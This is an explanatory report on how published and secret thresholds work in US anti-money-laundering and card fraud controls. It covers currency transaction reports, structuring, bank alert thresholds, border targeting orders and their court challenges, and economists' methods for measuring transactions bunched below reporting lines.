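# Published versus secret thresholds in anti-money-laundering and payment fraud controls

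## What the limits do and who knows them

Banks, card companies and governments use numerical limits to pick out payments that need attention. Anti-money-laundering limits help the authorities find the proceeds of crime entering or moving through the financial system. Payment fraud limits protect customers, banks and shops from people who spend money that is not theirs. In either field, a limit is published if anyone can look up the number, and secret if the institution withholds the number from the people the limit applies to, even if they know that a limit exists.

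A customer can meet both published and secret thresholds in one day. Suppose a restaurant owner in the United States deposits $10,400 in cash at her bank one morning. The teller asks for her driving licence and Social Security number and explains that the bank must report the deposit to the government. After lunch she wires money to an equipment supplier she has never paid before, and the transfer goes through. The amount exceeds a threshold in the bank's monitoring software, so an employee reviews the payment the next day, finds nothing odd and closes the case. On the evening of the deposit, she is buying tableware from several online shops when one rejects her card without giving a reason.

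She could have looked up the cash limit before she left home, but nobody will ever tell her about the limit on the transfer. She knows something stopped the card payment but cannot tell whether it was the price, the number of purchases she had made that evening, or a mistyped postcode.

### What a limit can trigger

Crossing a limit can lead to a report to the authorities, a review by the bank's own staff, a delay or a refusal. A report does not affect the payment, and neither does a review unless the reviewer decides to hold the money. A delay holds the money while somebody checks, and a refusal stops the payment. A review may end in a report, and the bank may later close the account.

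The restaurant's cash deposit led to a currency transaction report (CTR), which a US financial institution files when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Above this reporting threshold, a business must file whether or not it suspects anything, with some exemptions. The Treasury set the figure in 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Casinos and money transmitters also file these reports.

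A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report to the authorities that a transaction may involve crime or evasion of the reporting rules. Deciding whether to file one requires judgement. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, set out the test with the banking regulators in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). A bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000, alone or added to others, and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it meets one of several criteria, such as being designed by the customer to evade a reporting requirement.

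Structuring means arranging transactions in smaller amounts to avoid a reporting threshold. It is a crime in itself, and whether someone has committed it depends on their purpose. Under FinCEN's definition, a person can structure any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, over one or more days, even if the transactions never exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. A bank does not have to file a SAR just because a deposit is close to $10,000. A $9,600 deposit by the restaurant's owner would have been legal if that was all the restaurant had taken, but illegal if it had taken $10,400 and she had kept back $800 so that the bank would not report her.

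An alert threshold is a value in a bank's monitoring system above which the system flags a transaction for internal review. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025), a study using data from a Danish bank, describes the usual sequence, in which each bank sets its own confidential thresholds, the system raises alerts, and bank officers either dismiss an alert or report the transaction to the national authorities. The study adds that US banks generally set these thresholds below the public $10,000 line because they know that some customers will try to stay under it. A cash deposit can therefore be too small to require a currency transaction report (CTR) but large enough for bank staff to review.

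A card payment may fail because of a velocity limit, which restricts how many payments, or how much money, can pass within a set period. *Card declines*, a guide for merchants from the payment processor Stripe, lists large purchases and many transactions in a short time among the things that can make a card issuer suspect fraud and refuse a payment. A related control, the cumulative cap, blocks any payment that would take total spending over a period above a fixed amount. The difference matters to a customer who is told only that her card has failed, because a cap will keep blocking the payment until the period ends, while an issuer that suspects fraud may allow it once she has confirmed her identity.

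### Three degrees of disclosure

With the most open limits, the institution or the government publishes the number itself. FinCEN not only sets the CTR threshold in a regulation but also offers banks a plain-language pamphlet to hand to customers. The pamphlet, *Notice to Customers*, gives the $10,000 figure, explains why the bank wants identification, and warns that splitting up cash to avoid a report can bring up to five years in prison. Publication also lets outsiders argue about whether the number is right, which customers cannot do with an alert threshold they have never seen. Members of Congress and the banking industry have questioned the $10,000 line for years, and in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported.

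Many limits are partly secret, in that people can find out that they exist but not what they are. US consumer law treats this secrecy as an exception that a bank has to justify. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, known as Regulation E, along with an official commentary. CFPB's *§ 1005.7 Initial disclosures* requires a bank to tell a new customer about any limits on how often and how much she may transfer, generally in detail, even where the limits serve security. The bank may withhold particular details if their confidentiality is essential to the security of the account or the system, but it must still disclose that limits exist. The commentary's example is a bank that restricts cash machine withdrawals to $100 a day. The bank may tell customers that a daily limit applies without disclosing that the limit may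 lapse when its machines are offline. Customers have little honest use for that information, which would reveal a gap in the control.

Alert thresholds also belong in the middle, because the authorities publish the requirement to monitor transactions but banks conceal the settings. This secrecy can extend beyond the settings. In the Danish study, Jensen and colleagues withheld both the thresholds and the types of transaction they covered. They printed graphs of simulated data only, because they thought graphs of the real data, even rescaled, might help somebody work out which transactions the bank was watching.

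At the most secret end, neither the value of the limit nor its existence is public. The clearest US example is the geographic targeting order, by which FinCEN requires businesses in a particular area to report transactions above a specified value. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a business that receives such an order may not disclose its existence or terms to anyone except as the Treasury prescribes, and the order lasts at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, FinCEN historically did not publicise these orders, so generally only the businesses that received one knew about it. The same article reports that information from one order led federal investigators to a scheme that had moved $45 million from the United States to Mexico in 15 months. That was a success, but a single case does not show whether a publicly announced order would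 have done worse.

FinCEN now announces some of these orders. One, reissued for the southwest border, requires money services businesses, which offer financial services outside the banks, to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 in listed ZIP codes. A resident can look up both the amount and the place. So the authorities choose how much to disclose about a control, and they can choose differently even when using the same legal instrument.

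### Who the audiences are

When a reporting threshold is published, offenders can read it as easily as honest customers. A restaurant owner may learn from a pamphlet why the teller wants her licence, and a drug dealer may learn from the same pamphlet which deposits the bank must report. This is much of the case for secrecy. Much of the case against it is that honest customers far outnumber offenders.

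Bank staff have to work with the secret thresholds, or at least with the alerts they produce, so they are a possible source of leaks. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees who helped criminals launder money, and warn that confidential thresholds can give a false sense of security. The cases show that insiders sometimes help criminals, but not how often they pass on a threshold.

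Regulators can see a bank's monitoring settings, but customers may not. FinCEN expects a bank to match these settings to its risks, products, locations and customers, and a supervisor has to look at the settings to check this. Law enforcement agencies read the reports, and GAO counted 327 federal, state and local agencies with direct access to them.

Card payments also involve a merchant, who may know more or less than the customer about why a payment was refused. If Stripe blocks a payment as suspected fraud, it sends the merchant a code that identifies the reason and instructs the merchant to show the customer only a generic refusal. If the card issuer refuses the payment, the customer can usually learn more than the merchant, because issuers label most refusals as generic when they send them to merchants and discuss the specifics only with the cardholder. Even a specific code can be vague.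 Stripe's code for "card velocity exceeded" covers customers who have exceeded their balance, their credit limit or a limit on the transaction amount.

The newest audience is AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a customer's behalf, such as making purchases. An agent may receive a refusal as a machine-readable code, and its owner must decide whether to tell it its spending limits.

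### Silent and visible triggers

How much people know about a limit depends on what the institution announces and what they can observe when they cross it. The table shows both for some common US limits.

| Limit | What it triggers | Degree of disclosure | Does the person learn that the limit was hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash over $10,000 in a day | CTR | Number published | Usually, because the bank asks for identification |
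| $5,000 minimum for a SAR, combined with suspicion | SAR | Number published | No; the bank may not reveal the report |
| Bank's alert threshold | Staff review | Existence published, number secret | No, unless the review leads to questions or a delay |
| Daily cash machine limit | Refusal | Number generally published; some details may be secret | Yes |
| Card issuer's velocity limit for fraud | Refusal | Existence published, number often secret | Sees the refusal, often not the reason |
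| Unannounced geographic targeting order | Report | Neither published | Perhaps, from an unexpected request for identification |

The last column matters because a customer can learn about the threshold from a visible refusal. Suppose a card issuer refuses every purchase above a secret amount and considers nothing else. A customer whose $400 purchase succeeds and whose $900 purchase fails now knows that the limit lies between the two, and further refusals can narrow that range. If the secret amount were an alert threshold instead, both purchases would go through and she would learn nothing about it.

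Real refusals are harder to interpret than this because issuers' systems also weigh spending habits, the account balance and whether the card details match. The same $900 might pass on another day, and a generic message hides which factor decided the outcome. Stripe also warns that issuers may treat repeated attempts as a sign of fraud, so it is risky to learn by trying again. All this helps keep the threshold secret, but it also leaves honest customers unable to tell what they need to fix.

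A customer may notice what follows a silent alert, because the review can end with the bank asking where some money came from, restricting an account or closing it. US agencies confirmed in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that banks may discuss these steps, and the suspicious transactions behind them, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists. The agencies accept that a person who knows the rules may guess that the bank has filed one. But a customer who guesses this learns little about the alert threshold, because the guess comes after a member of staff has looked at many facts besides the amount, and often long after the payment.

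Anti-money-laundering monitoring is meant to inform investigators, so it can work without stopping a payment. A fraud control meant to prevent a loss has to stop the payment, and the person trying to make it will notice. Thresholds are therefore easier to keep secret in money-laundering monitoring than in fraud controls at the checkout.

Knowledge of a limit does not always work against the institution that set it. A customer who knows her daily cash machine limit can plan around it without harming anyone. A launderer who knows a bank's alert threshold may be able to keep every payment below it, leaving the bank with nothing to review. Many law enforcement agencies told GAO in an earlier review that they regard currency transaction reports (CTRs) as an important source of information, even though the government prints the $10,000 reporting threshold on pamphlets, which should make it the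 easiest limit to avoid. Which limits benefit from publication, and which stop working once they are published?

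## How the published $10,000 reporting line works

The $10,000 cash threshold is public, yet it still produced 20.9 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2023, by GAO's count. Most people who handle that much cash have no reason to avoid the report. Those who do avoid it risk prosecution, because avoiding the report is a crime and banks look for signs of it.

### What the bank does

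The rule applies to physical cash. A bank separately totals the cash a customer pays in and the cash she takes out over one business day, and files a CTR if either total exceeds $10,000. Suppose the restaurant owner pays in $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at a different branch in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it must treat them as a single deposit of $11,000 and report it.

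The Treasury added this daily sum in 1987 to deal with customers who split up their cash. The bank has to combine transactions made by the same person at the counter, and also those made on behalf of the same person or business. If two employees each deposit $6,000 of the restaurant's takings on the same day, the bank therefore has to file a report. Many institutions told GAO that they find this difficult, and they interpret the rule differently, so a customer can know the $10,000 threshold without knowing at what amount her bank will ask for her licence. One large bank collects details about the person at the counter from $500 upwards, in case later transactions take the day's total over the threshold. Three others do not collect them for transactions below $10,000.

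When a CTR is due, bank staff check the identity of the person handling the cash, collect details about the cash's owner if that is someone else, and complete a form with 57 fields. They normally have 15 days to file it electronically, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) about its orders for the Mexican border. The report goes into a database that investigators search by name, date of birth or other identifying details.

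Banks can exempt some customers from reporting, including government bodies, listed companies and certain established businesses. Large and regional banks told GAO they seldom do so, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the reports. Many smaller institutions said they filed few exemptions because many of their business customers did not qualify. As a result, banks keep filing reports on customers they have no reason to suspect.

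### Why the figure is still $10,000

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement but did not say how large a transaction had to be, so the Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation finalised in 1972. GAO calculated that the threshold would have had to be about $72,880 in 2023 to keep up with inflation, so the rule now covers cash sums worth about a seventh of the original minimum.

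Annual CTR filings rose by about 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, from 12.9 million to 20.9 million. Inflation probably explains some of the increase, but bank software may also have contributed, because it has become better than tellers at spotting transactions that belong together. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, banks and other businesses would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65 percent.

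The government has considered raising the $10,000 threshold several times. FinCEN studied the idea with an advisory group in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, but left the threshold unchanged both times. Congress then ordered the Treasury to review both the reporting rules and the threshold by January 2022, including whether to link the threshold to inflation. The Treasury had finished neither review by mid-2024, and FinCEN officials told GAO that competing priorities had delayed the review of the rules.

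No single decision explains why the threshold has stayed at $10,000, but law enforcement agencies, which use the reports, and financial institutions, which pay to file them, want different things. An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime, and 52 percent thought a lower one would help them. Most of the banks and credit unions GAO interviewed said a higher threshold would reduce their workload. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, while some institutions put it at between $10 and $81. The total for all CTRs filed in 2023 would be about $71 million at $3.40 per report and about $1.7 billion at $81.

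### How much the authorities use the reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's online portal during that period. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems, so GAO combined usage records from the portal and those systems for 2023. It found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year.

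These figures are rough because an investigator can read the main details of a CTR on the portal's search screen without opening it, and one agency's system counts a report as opened whenever it appears on a page with other material. In a survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies said they had used CTRs since 2021, and 91 percent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. The earlier percentages can be low even though most agencies use CTRs, because investigators treat the reports as a reference database. When they start investigating someone, they check whether that person has handled large amounts of cash, and nobody can tell in advance whose name they will need.

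A better test is whether investigators could manage without currency transaction reports (CTRs). An estimated 90 percent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) on matters other than structuring instead of CTRs, and 64 percent said they could have done so about as efficiently. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) traced about 35 cases a year to CTRs between 2020 and 2022. Few other agencies track what the reports lead to, so it is hard to say how many crimes would have gone unsolved with a higher threshold.

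GAO recommended that FinCEN cut the number of unused reports, for instance by raising the threshold or allowing more exemptions. IRS investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. The data partly support both positions. Agencies opened a somewhat larger share of reports on sums above $50,000 (3.4 percent) than of reports on smaller sums (2.2 percent). But small transactions are so common that most of the reports agencies opened concerned $20,000 or less.

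### Avoidance as evidence

A person with $30,000 in criminal cash can deposit it all at once and appear in a currency transaction report, or split it up and risk a suspicious activity report for structuring. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many of these officials saw that as an advantage, since splitting up cash makes criminals easier to detect by other means.

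Publishing the threshold also helps prosecutors. Structuring is a crime only if the purpose is to evade the report, so it matters whether the suspect knew about the threshold. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that handles money laundering cases, argued against raising the threshold partly because they thought it would be harder to prove that a suspect knew the new one. Proving knowledge of a secret threshold would be harder still, since few people would know it.

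Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. These figures don't give a rate of use, because several agencies may open the same report. Still, investigators appear to consult structuring SARs much more often, relative to their number, than they consult CTRs.

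People with lawful money can also trigger structuring SARs. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers are uncomfortable giving personal details, so they cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones. The bank may then have to file a SAR describing what the customer did, and it cannot tell the customer about the report. If the restaurant owner did this to protect her privacy, the bank would be reporting a possible crime rather than routinely reporting lawful takings. A structuring SAR is therefore good evidence that someone may have wanted to avoid a CTR, but much weaker evidence of where the money came from.

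### What changed when businesses closed in 2020

Instead of splitting up deposits (structuring), a launderer can mix criminal cash with the takings of a real restaurant or concert venue, where large deposits look normal. Ruehsen and Murphy (2024), in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?*, used the pandemic to study how criminals choose between the two. They reasoned that when cash businesses closed in the spring of 2020, launderers would have had nowhere to mix their money and would have turned to structuring, which is easier for banks to detect.

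The study used about ten years of monthly figures from FinCEN's public statistics, covering structuring SARs from banks and from money services businesses. It used a statistical test to find the month in which the average number of reports shifted, and a second method to check how many distinct periods the figures contained. For both types of institution, two periods fit best, one before the shift and one after. The test dated the shift to June 2020 for money services businesses and August 2020 for banks. The banks' reports had begun to rise in April, but this kind of test tends to date a gradual change to somewhere in its middle.

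Banks filed 53 percent more structuring SARs a year in 2021–2023 than in 2014–2019. Reports from money services businesses peaked in 2021, then fell back to their 2020 level and were on course to total about 600,000 in 2023. These totals include suspected attempts to avoid the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules, some of which apply to smaller sums, so they do not measure avoidance of the $10,000 threshold alone. GAO's narrower count, which covers transactions below that threshold, was more than 500,000 structuring SARs in 2023.

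The study counts reports, and banks may have filed more because they were looking harder. Ruehsen and Murphy accept this possibility but doubt that it alone could explain a 53 percent increase. The timing supports them, since the banks' reports began to rise just as businesses were closing. It is harder to explain why the reports stayed high after most businesses had reopened. They suggest that some businesses had closed for good and that others now took more electronic payments, leaving less cash in which to hide criminal money. That is plausible, but the pandemic also changed how honest people used cash, and national totals cannot separate that change from the effect on criminals. Comparing places that closed their businesses at different times would have been a stronger test.

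If the explanation is right, it complicates the officials' view that the threshold makes criminals easier to detect. Before 2020, the threshold may have pushed many of them into restaurants and concert venues, where banks are less likely to notice them.

### Deposits just under $10,000

According to a trade article that Ruehsen and Murphy cite, banks' software can detect possible structuring from the size and frequency of deposits, and compliance staff now see the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs) as something of a nuisance. The article also reports that many investigators have become reluctant to open structuring cases, partly because the transaction times in the records do not always match. Many of these SARs may therefore add little to investigations.

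In FAQs issued in October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a deposit close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report (SAR). Some honest deposits will always fall just below the threshold, so researchers who estimate bunching look for more transactions there than expected.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a bank's customers each make one deposit just under $10,000, and 50 of them are trying to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). If the bank reports all 1,000 for structuring, 95 percent of its reports are about people who did nothing wrong. Suppose it instead reports only customers who show another sign of avoidance, such as taking back part of their cash when the teller mentions the form. If this identifies 40 of the 50 avoiders and 60 of the other customers, the bank files 100 reports and 40 percent of them are correct. Investigators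 have far fewer reports to read, but the bank doesn't report ten people who were breaking the law.

Whether the real trade-off is as favourable depends on how many banks had been filing SARs because of the amount alone, and how often the amount was the only clue. A fall in SARs after October 2025 would show that banks had changed their practice, but not whether the missing reports would have been useful. The guidance did not change the offence. It should mainly help honest customers whose takings happen to come to $9,600, though it may also help careful offenders who leave no other sign.

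### Lower thresholds at the border

A published limit can also change quickly. In March 2025 FinCEN issued a geographic targeting order for money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as shops that exchange pesos, cash cheques and wire money. The order required them to file CTRs on cash transactions of $200 or more. FinCEN has since replaced the order three times.

| Dates in force | Threshold | Area |
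|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 | A wider border area |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 | Parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas |
| September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 | Listed ZIP codes in New Mexico and Texas |

FinCEN (2025) presented the move to $1,000 as a way to target illicit transactions while reducing the burden on legitimate businesses. Businesses apply this border threshold to each transaction separately, whereas they add up a day's cash for the national $10,000 rule. To partly make up for this, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) encourages them to file voluntary SARs on transactions that seem designed to avoid the $1,000 threshold.

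FinCEN does not appear to have published how many reports these orders produced or what investigators did with them. The best available figure comes from Valuta, a money services business that challenged the $200 threshold in court and was filing more than 53 CTRs a day (Reason, 2025). By FinCEN's own estimate of about eight minutes per CTR, filing 53 a day would take about seven hours, which could be a full-time job for one employee at a small shop. Valuta had an interest in showing that the burden was heavy, and its experience may not have been typical.

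Several courts blocked the $200 order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025) stopped FinCEN from enforcing it anywhere in that district while the case continued. Welsch's *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision on 13 July 2026, finding that FinCEN had probably broken the rules for making federal regulations. The judges were divided, but the majority accepted that one business owner was likely to be harmed by the paperwork and by losing customers wary of the reports, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026).

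The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit went further on 7 December 2026, when it upheld another block on the same order. Its chief judge wrote that FinCEN seemed to have "plucked the number out of thin air" (Willis, 2026, *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'*). The government had defended the figure with an internal memo that listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such businesses, neither of them on the border. The court also found that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully by not asking for public comments first.

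These rulings concerned the $200 threshold. The $1,000 order remains in force in the listed ZIP codes, except for businesses that an injunction protects. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the latest version dropped California and Arizona. Publication made this kind of dispute possible, because shop owners could describe the burden openly and judges could ask where the number came from. If the order had been confidential, the owners could not have told customers why they wanted identification for a $300 exchange.

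### Changes to the national thresholds

Away from the border, the government has been moving towards less reporting. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had proposed lowering the threshold at which financial institutions must keep records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN had also proposed a lower threshold for the Travel Rule, which requires institutions to pass on identifying information with a transfer. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reported that the agencies withdrew the plans in November 2026, leaving both thresholds at $3,000. The plans were six years old and would also have covered cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. These rules concern records rather than automatic reports to the government, but their thresholds are also public.

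The national CTR threshold was still $10,000 in early December 2026. PYMNTS reported that in September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both CTRs and SARs to reduce the burden on community banks. These thresholds would take into account how long a customer had been with the bank. According to GAO's figures, even a modest increase would eliminate most CTRs, and it might also reduce the number of structuring SARs, since fewer people would have a report to avoid.

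A threshold that depended on how long a customer had been with the bank could still be public, but customers would need to know more than one number to work out which rule applied to them. Prosecutors might also have a harder case to make, because they would need to show that a suspect had been avoiding the threshold for his own account rather than one shared by everyone.

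## Measuring how transactions cluster below a published line

If people avoid a published threshold by keeping their transactions small, more transactions will fall just below it than otherwise would. Economists call this bunching. Anyone with the data can count the transactions just below the threshold, but estimating how many would have been there anyway is much harder.

### How the estimate works

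Economists developed the standard method to study taxes, because some people, especially the self-employed, report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the transactions into bins of equal width, such as $10, and count how many fall into each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins just below the threshold, where any bunching would appear.
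3. For each bin left out, subtract the fitted count from the actual count, then add up the differences. The total is the excess, B.
4. Divide B by the average fitted count in those bins. The result is b.

The curve is usually a polynomial, a formula that uses the transaction amount, its square, its cube and sometimes higher powers, so that it can bend to follow the data. Its values in the omitted bins estimate the counterfactual distribution, meaning how many transactions of each size there would have been if nobody had adjusted to the threshold. If researchers included those bins in the fit, the extra transactions would pull the curve upwards and hide part of the excess.

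Suppose the threshold is $1,000 and a researcher fits the curve without the ten bins between $900 and $1,000. The curve predicts 1,000 transactions in each of these bins, or 10,000 in total, but they hold 12,500. The excess, B, is therefore 2,500. Dividing B by 1,000 gives a b of 2.5, which means the excess would fill two and a half ordinary bins. Dividing b by the number of bins gives 0.25, so the range holds 25 percent more transactions than the curve predicts.

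The value of b depends on bin width, so it is easy to misread. With twenty $5 bins, each expected to hold 500 transactions, the same data would give a b of 5, although the excess would still be 25 percent.

Some of the excess may be due to chance. Even far from the threshold, the actual counts don't lie exactly on the curve, and researchers use these errors to judge how uncertain b is. In a procedure called bootstrapping, a computer draws errors at random, allowing repeats, adds them to the fitted counts to create a new dataset, and recalculates b. The spread of b over 1,000 or so rounds gives its standard error. A b of 2.5 is unlikely to be due to chance if its standard error is 0.5, but could easily be if the standard error is 2.

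Bootstrapping does not test whether the curve had the right shape. The method assumes that the counts would change smoothly from one bin to the next if there were no threshold, and Jensen and colleagues point out that whether this is reasonable depends on the type of transaction. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation at placebo thresholds, which are amounts where no rule applies. If they find bunching there too, something other than the rule may be causing the bunching at the real threshold.

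People like round numbers, which is a common source of error in measuring bunching. Where a rule applies from $1,000 upwards, payments of exactly $1,000 count as above the line. They raise the fitted curve and make bunching below the line harder to detect. The US cash rule has the opposite problem. It covers cash "exceeding" $10,000, as GAO puts it, so a deposit of exactly $10,000 goes unreported. A customer who likes round numbers would look like one avoiding a report.

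### Cryptocurrency trades around 1,000 dollars or euros

Banks rarely share their records with researchers, but many cryptocurrency exchanges, which convert digital currencies into ordinary money, publish the time, size and price of each trade. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, used this data to study a rule on screening customers, which means collecting and verifying details of their identity and income. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, called on its members to make exchanges screen customers for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Customers go through screening once and can then trade any amount.

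Nershi collected about 150 million trades in Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most heavily traded cryptocurrencies, from 66 exchanges between July and early September 2020. Some exchanges invent trades to look busier than they are, so she removed exchanges with implausible data. She also removed trading pairs, such as Bitcoin to dollars on one exchange, that had too few trades. The final sample had 22 exchanges and 45 trading pairs.

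By July 2020, countries had responded to the new standard in three ways, so Nershi could compare the three groups. If customers were avoiding screening, trades should bunch below the threshold only in countries where screening depended on trade size. She also tested placebo thresholds at 500 and 1,500 dollars or euros, and at the equivalents in yen.

| Who the exchange had to screen | Examples | Bunching below 1,000? | Bunching below a placebo threshold? |
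|---|---|---|---|
| Customers trading 1,000 or more | Japan, Estonia | Yes, except in Ethereum-to-yen trades | Only in Ethereum-to-yen trades |
| Every customer | Australia, United States | No | Yes, below $500 in Bitcoin trades |
| Nobody yet | Turkey | No | Yes, below $500 in Bitcoin and Ethereum trades |

The results mostly fit the prediction. They also help with the round-number problem, which is more complicated here because people like round amounts of cryptocurrency too. When Bitcoin costs $9,500, a trade of exactly 0.1 Bitcoin comes to $950, just under the threshold. But customers on all three kinds of exchange can make that trade, so it should have produced bunching on all of them. The placebo results are less clear because they include bunching below $500. Nershi attributes this to small trades being more common on the exchanges where she found it, which would mean that the method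 can show bunching where no rule exists. The difference between the three groups is therefore better evidence than any single estimate.

An earlier draft of the study, Nershi (2020), *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, contains a more direct test. One British exchange applied its threshold in euros whatever currency the customer was buying. Trades from Ethereum into euros clustered just below 1,000 euros, and trades into dollars clustered around $1,115, just below the dollar equivalent. A preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain a cluster at $1,115. Trades from Ethereum into Bitcoin did not require screening and showed no such cluster. The evidence comes from only one exchange, but the pattern is hard to explain without the rule.

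Some of the later estimates also rest on very few exchanges. Nershi had two for Bitcoin-to-dollar trades and one for Bitcoin-to-euro trades, so a quirk of one company's customers or software could affect the result. When she looked at the 70 euros below the threshold instead of the 100 euros below it, the estimate for Bitcoin-to-euro trades fell to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant, though most of the other estimates held up.

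### How large the bunching was

Nershi overstates the size of the bunching. Her most striking example is Coinmetro, an exchange in Estonia, where b was 58.8 with a standard error of 8.4. She writes that there were nearly 59 times more transactions below the threshold than predicted. But her formula divides the excess by the average height of a single bin, and the range contained ten bins, so the excess was about six times the expected number of trades. That is still very large, and it remains just as statistically significant because the correction shrinks the estimate and its standard error in the same proportion.

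This misreading matters more for the combined results. Nershi says most of these show two to three times more trades than expected, and that the Bitcoin-to-yen result shows eight times more. An estimate of two to three actually means an excess of 20 to 30 percent, and an estimate of eight means 80 percent. So a sizeable minority of the trades just below the threshold were probably there because of the rule, but on most exchanges the majority would have been there anyway.

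### Before and after a new rule

The British Virgin Islands introduced the $1,000 rule on 10 July 2020, while Nershi was collecting data. She compared the change on two exchanges there with the change over the same period on exchanges that still had no rule. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect both groups. She divided the $500 range around the threshold into 50 bins, each of which would hold 2 percent of the trades if they were evenly spread. In the bin just below $1,000, the share rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 points for Ethereum, relative to the unregulated exchanges. She found no similar increase at $500 or $1,500.

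These are large changes, but Nershi had little data from before the rule and did not know how quickly the exchanges had begun to apply it. She presents the test only as supporting evidence. Her separate estimates of bunching on the islands are less consistent with this result. Over the $100 below the threshold, b fell after the rule from 3.7 to 3.1 for Bitcoin and from 3.5 to 2.7 for Ethereum, although the earlier Ethereum figure was not statistically significant. Customers may have moved closer to the threshold without the total excess growing.

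She suggests that Bitcoin traders may have been anticipating the rule. Trades in round amounts of Bitcoin could also explain it. Bitcoin cost a little over $9,000 in early July, so a trade of 0.1 Bitcoin would have fallen within the range.

Nershi also concludes that the exchanges did too little about the bunching. The international standard requires them to screen customers above the line and to look for those who split up trades to stay below it, yet the bunching persisted throughout the two months. She cannot tell from her data whether an exchange had reported such customers to the authorities while letting them continue to trade, as banks often do. But if the rule was meant to identify people before they traded large sums, it was not working well.

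Nershi proposes screening trades at random, with a higher chance for larger trades. If each trade had a 5 percent chance of being checked, someone who split a large sum into 20 trades would have about a 64 percent chance of facing at least one check. An exchange could publish those odds without giving anyone a safe amount to stay below. Some honest customers would have to identify themselves for small trades, though Nershi argues that total screening need not increase.

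### Mexico's tax on cash deposits

Mexico provides clearer evidence because its government introduced, moved and then abolished a threshold. From July 2008 it charged businesses a 2 percent tax on the portion of their monthly cash deposits above 25,000 pesos. In January 2010 it raised the rate to 3 percent and lowered the threshold to 15,000 pesos (about $1,200). It repealed the tax in January 2014.

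Bachas, Higgins and Jensen (2020), in *Towards a Cashless Economy?*, followed the accounts of about 73,000 small and medium-sized businesses at a large Mexican bank. Deposits did not cluster at 25,000 pesos in December 2006, before the tax, but they clustered sharply there in December 2008. By December 2010 the cluster had moved to 15,000 pesos, and in 2014 it disappeared. The researchers show this in graphs and do not estimate b for the deposits. Still, a preference for round numbers could not explain why businesses stopped favouring 25,000 pesos in the year the threshold fell to 15,000.

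A tax gives people a stronger motive to stay below a threshold than a reporting requirement does. Every business above the line pays the tax, whereas a currency transaction report (CTR) takes an honest customer little more than a few minutes at the counter. Under the later Mexican rules, a business depositing 30,000 pesos a month would have owed 450 pesos. The Mexican results therefore show that businesses can respond very precisely to a published threshold, but not that they would respond as strongly to a reporting threshold.

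The comparison is not entirely one-sided, because the tax was small for businesses close to the line. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* distinguishes between kinks, which are thresholds where the cost starts to rise gradually, and notches, where it jumps. Mexico's tax was a kink, so a business that went 1,000 pesos over the later threshold owed only 30 pesos. A reporting threshold is a notch, because one extra dollar triggers a report. Mexico had also introduced the tax partly to track the use of cash, so some businesses may have stayed below the line to avoid attention as well as to save money, and the graphs cannot separate these motives.

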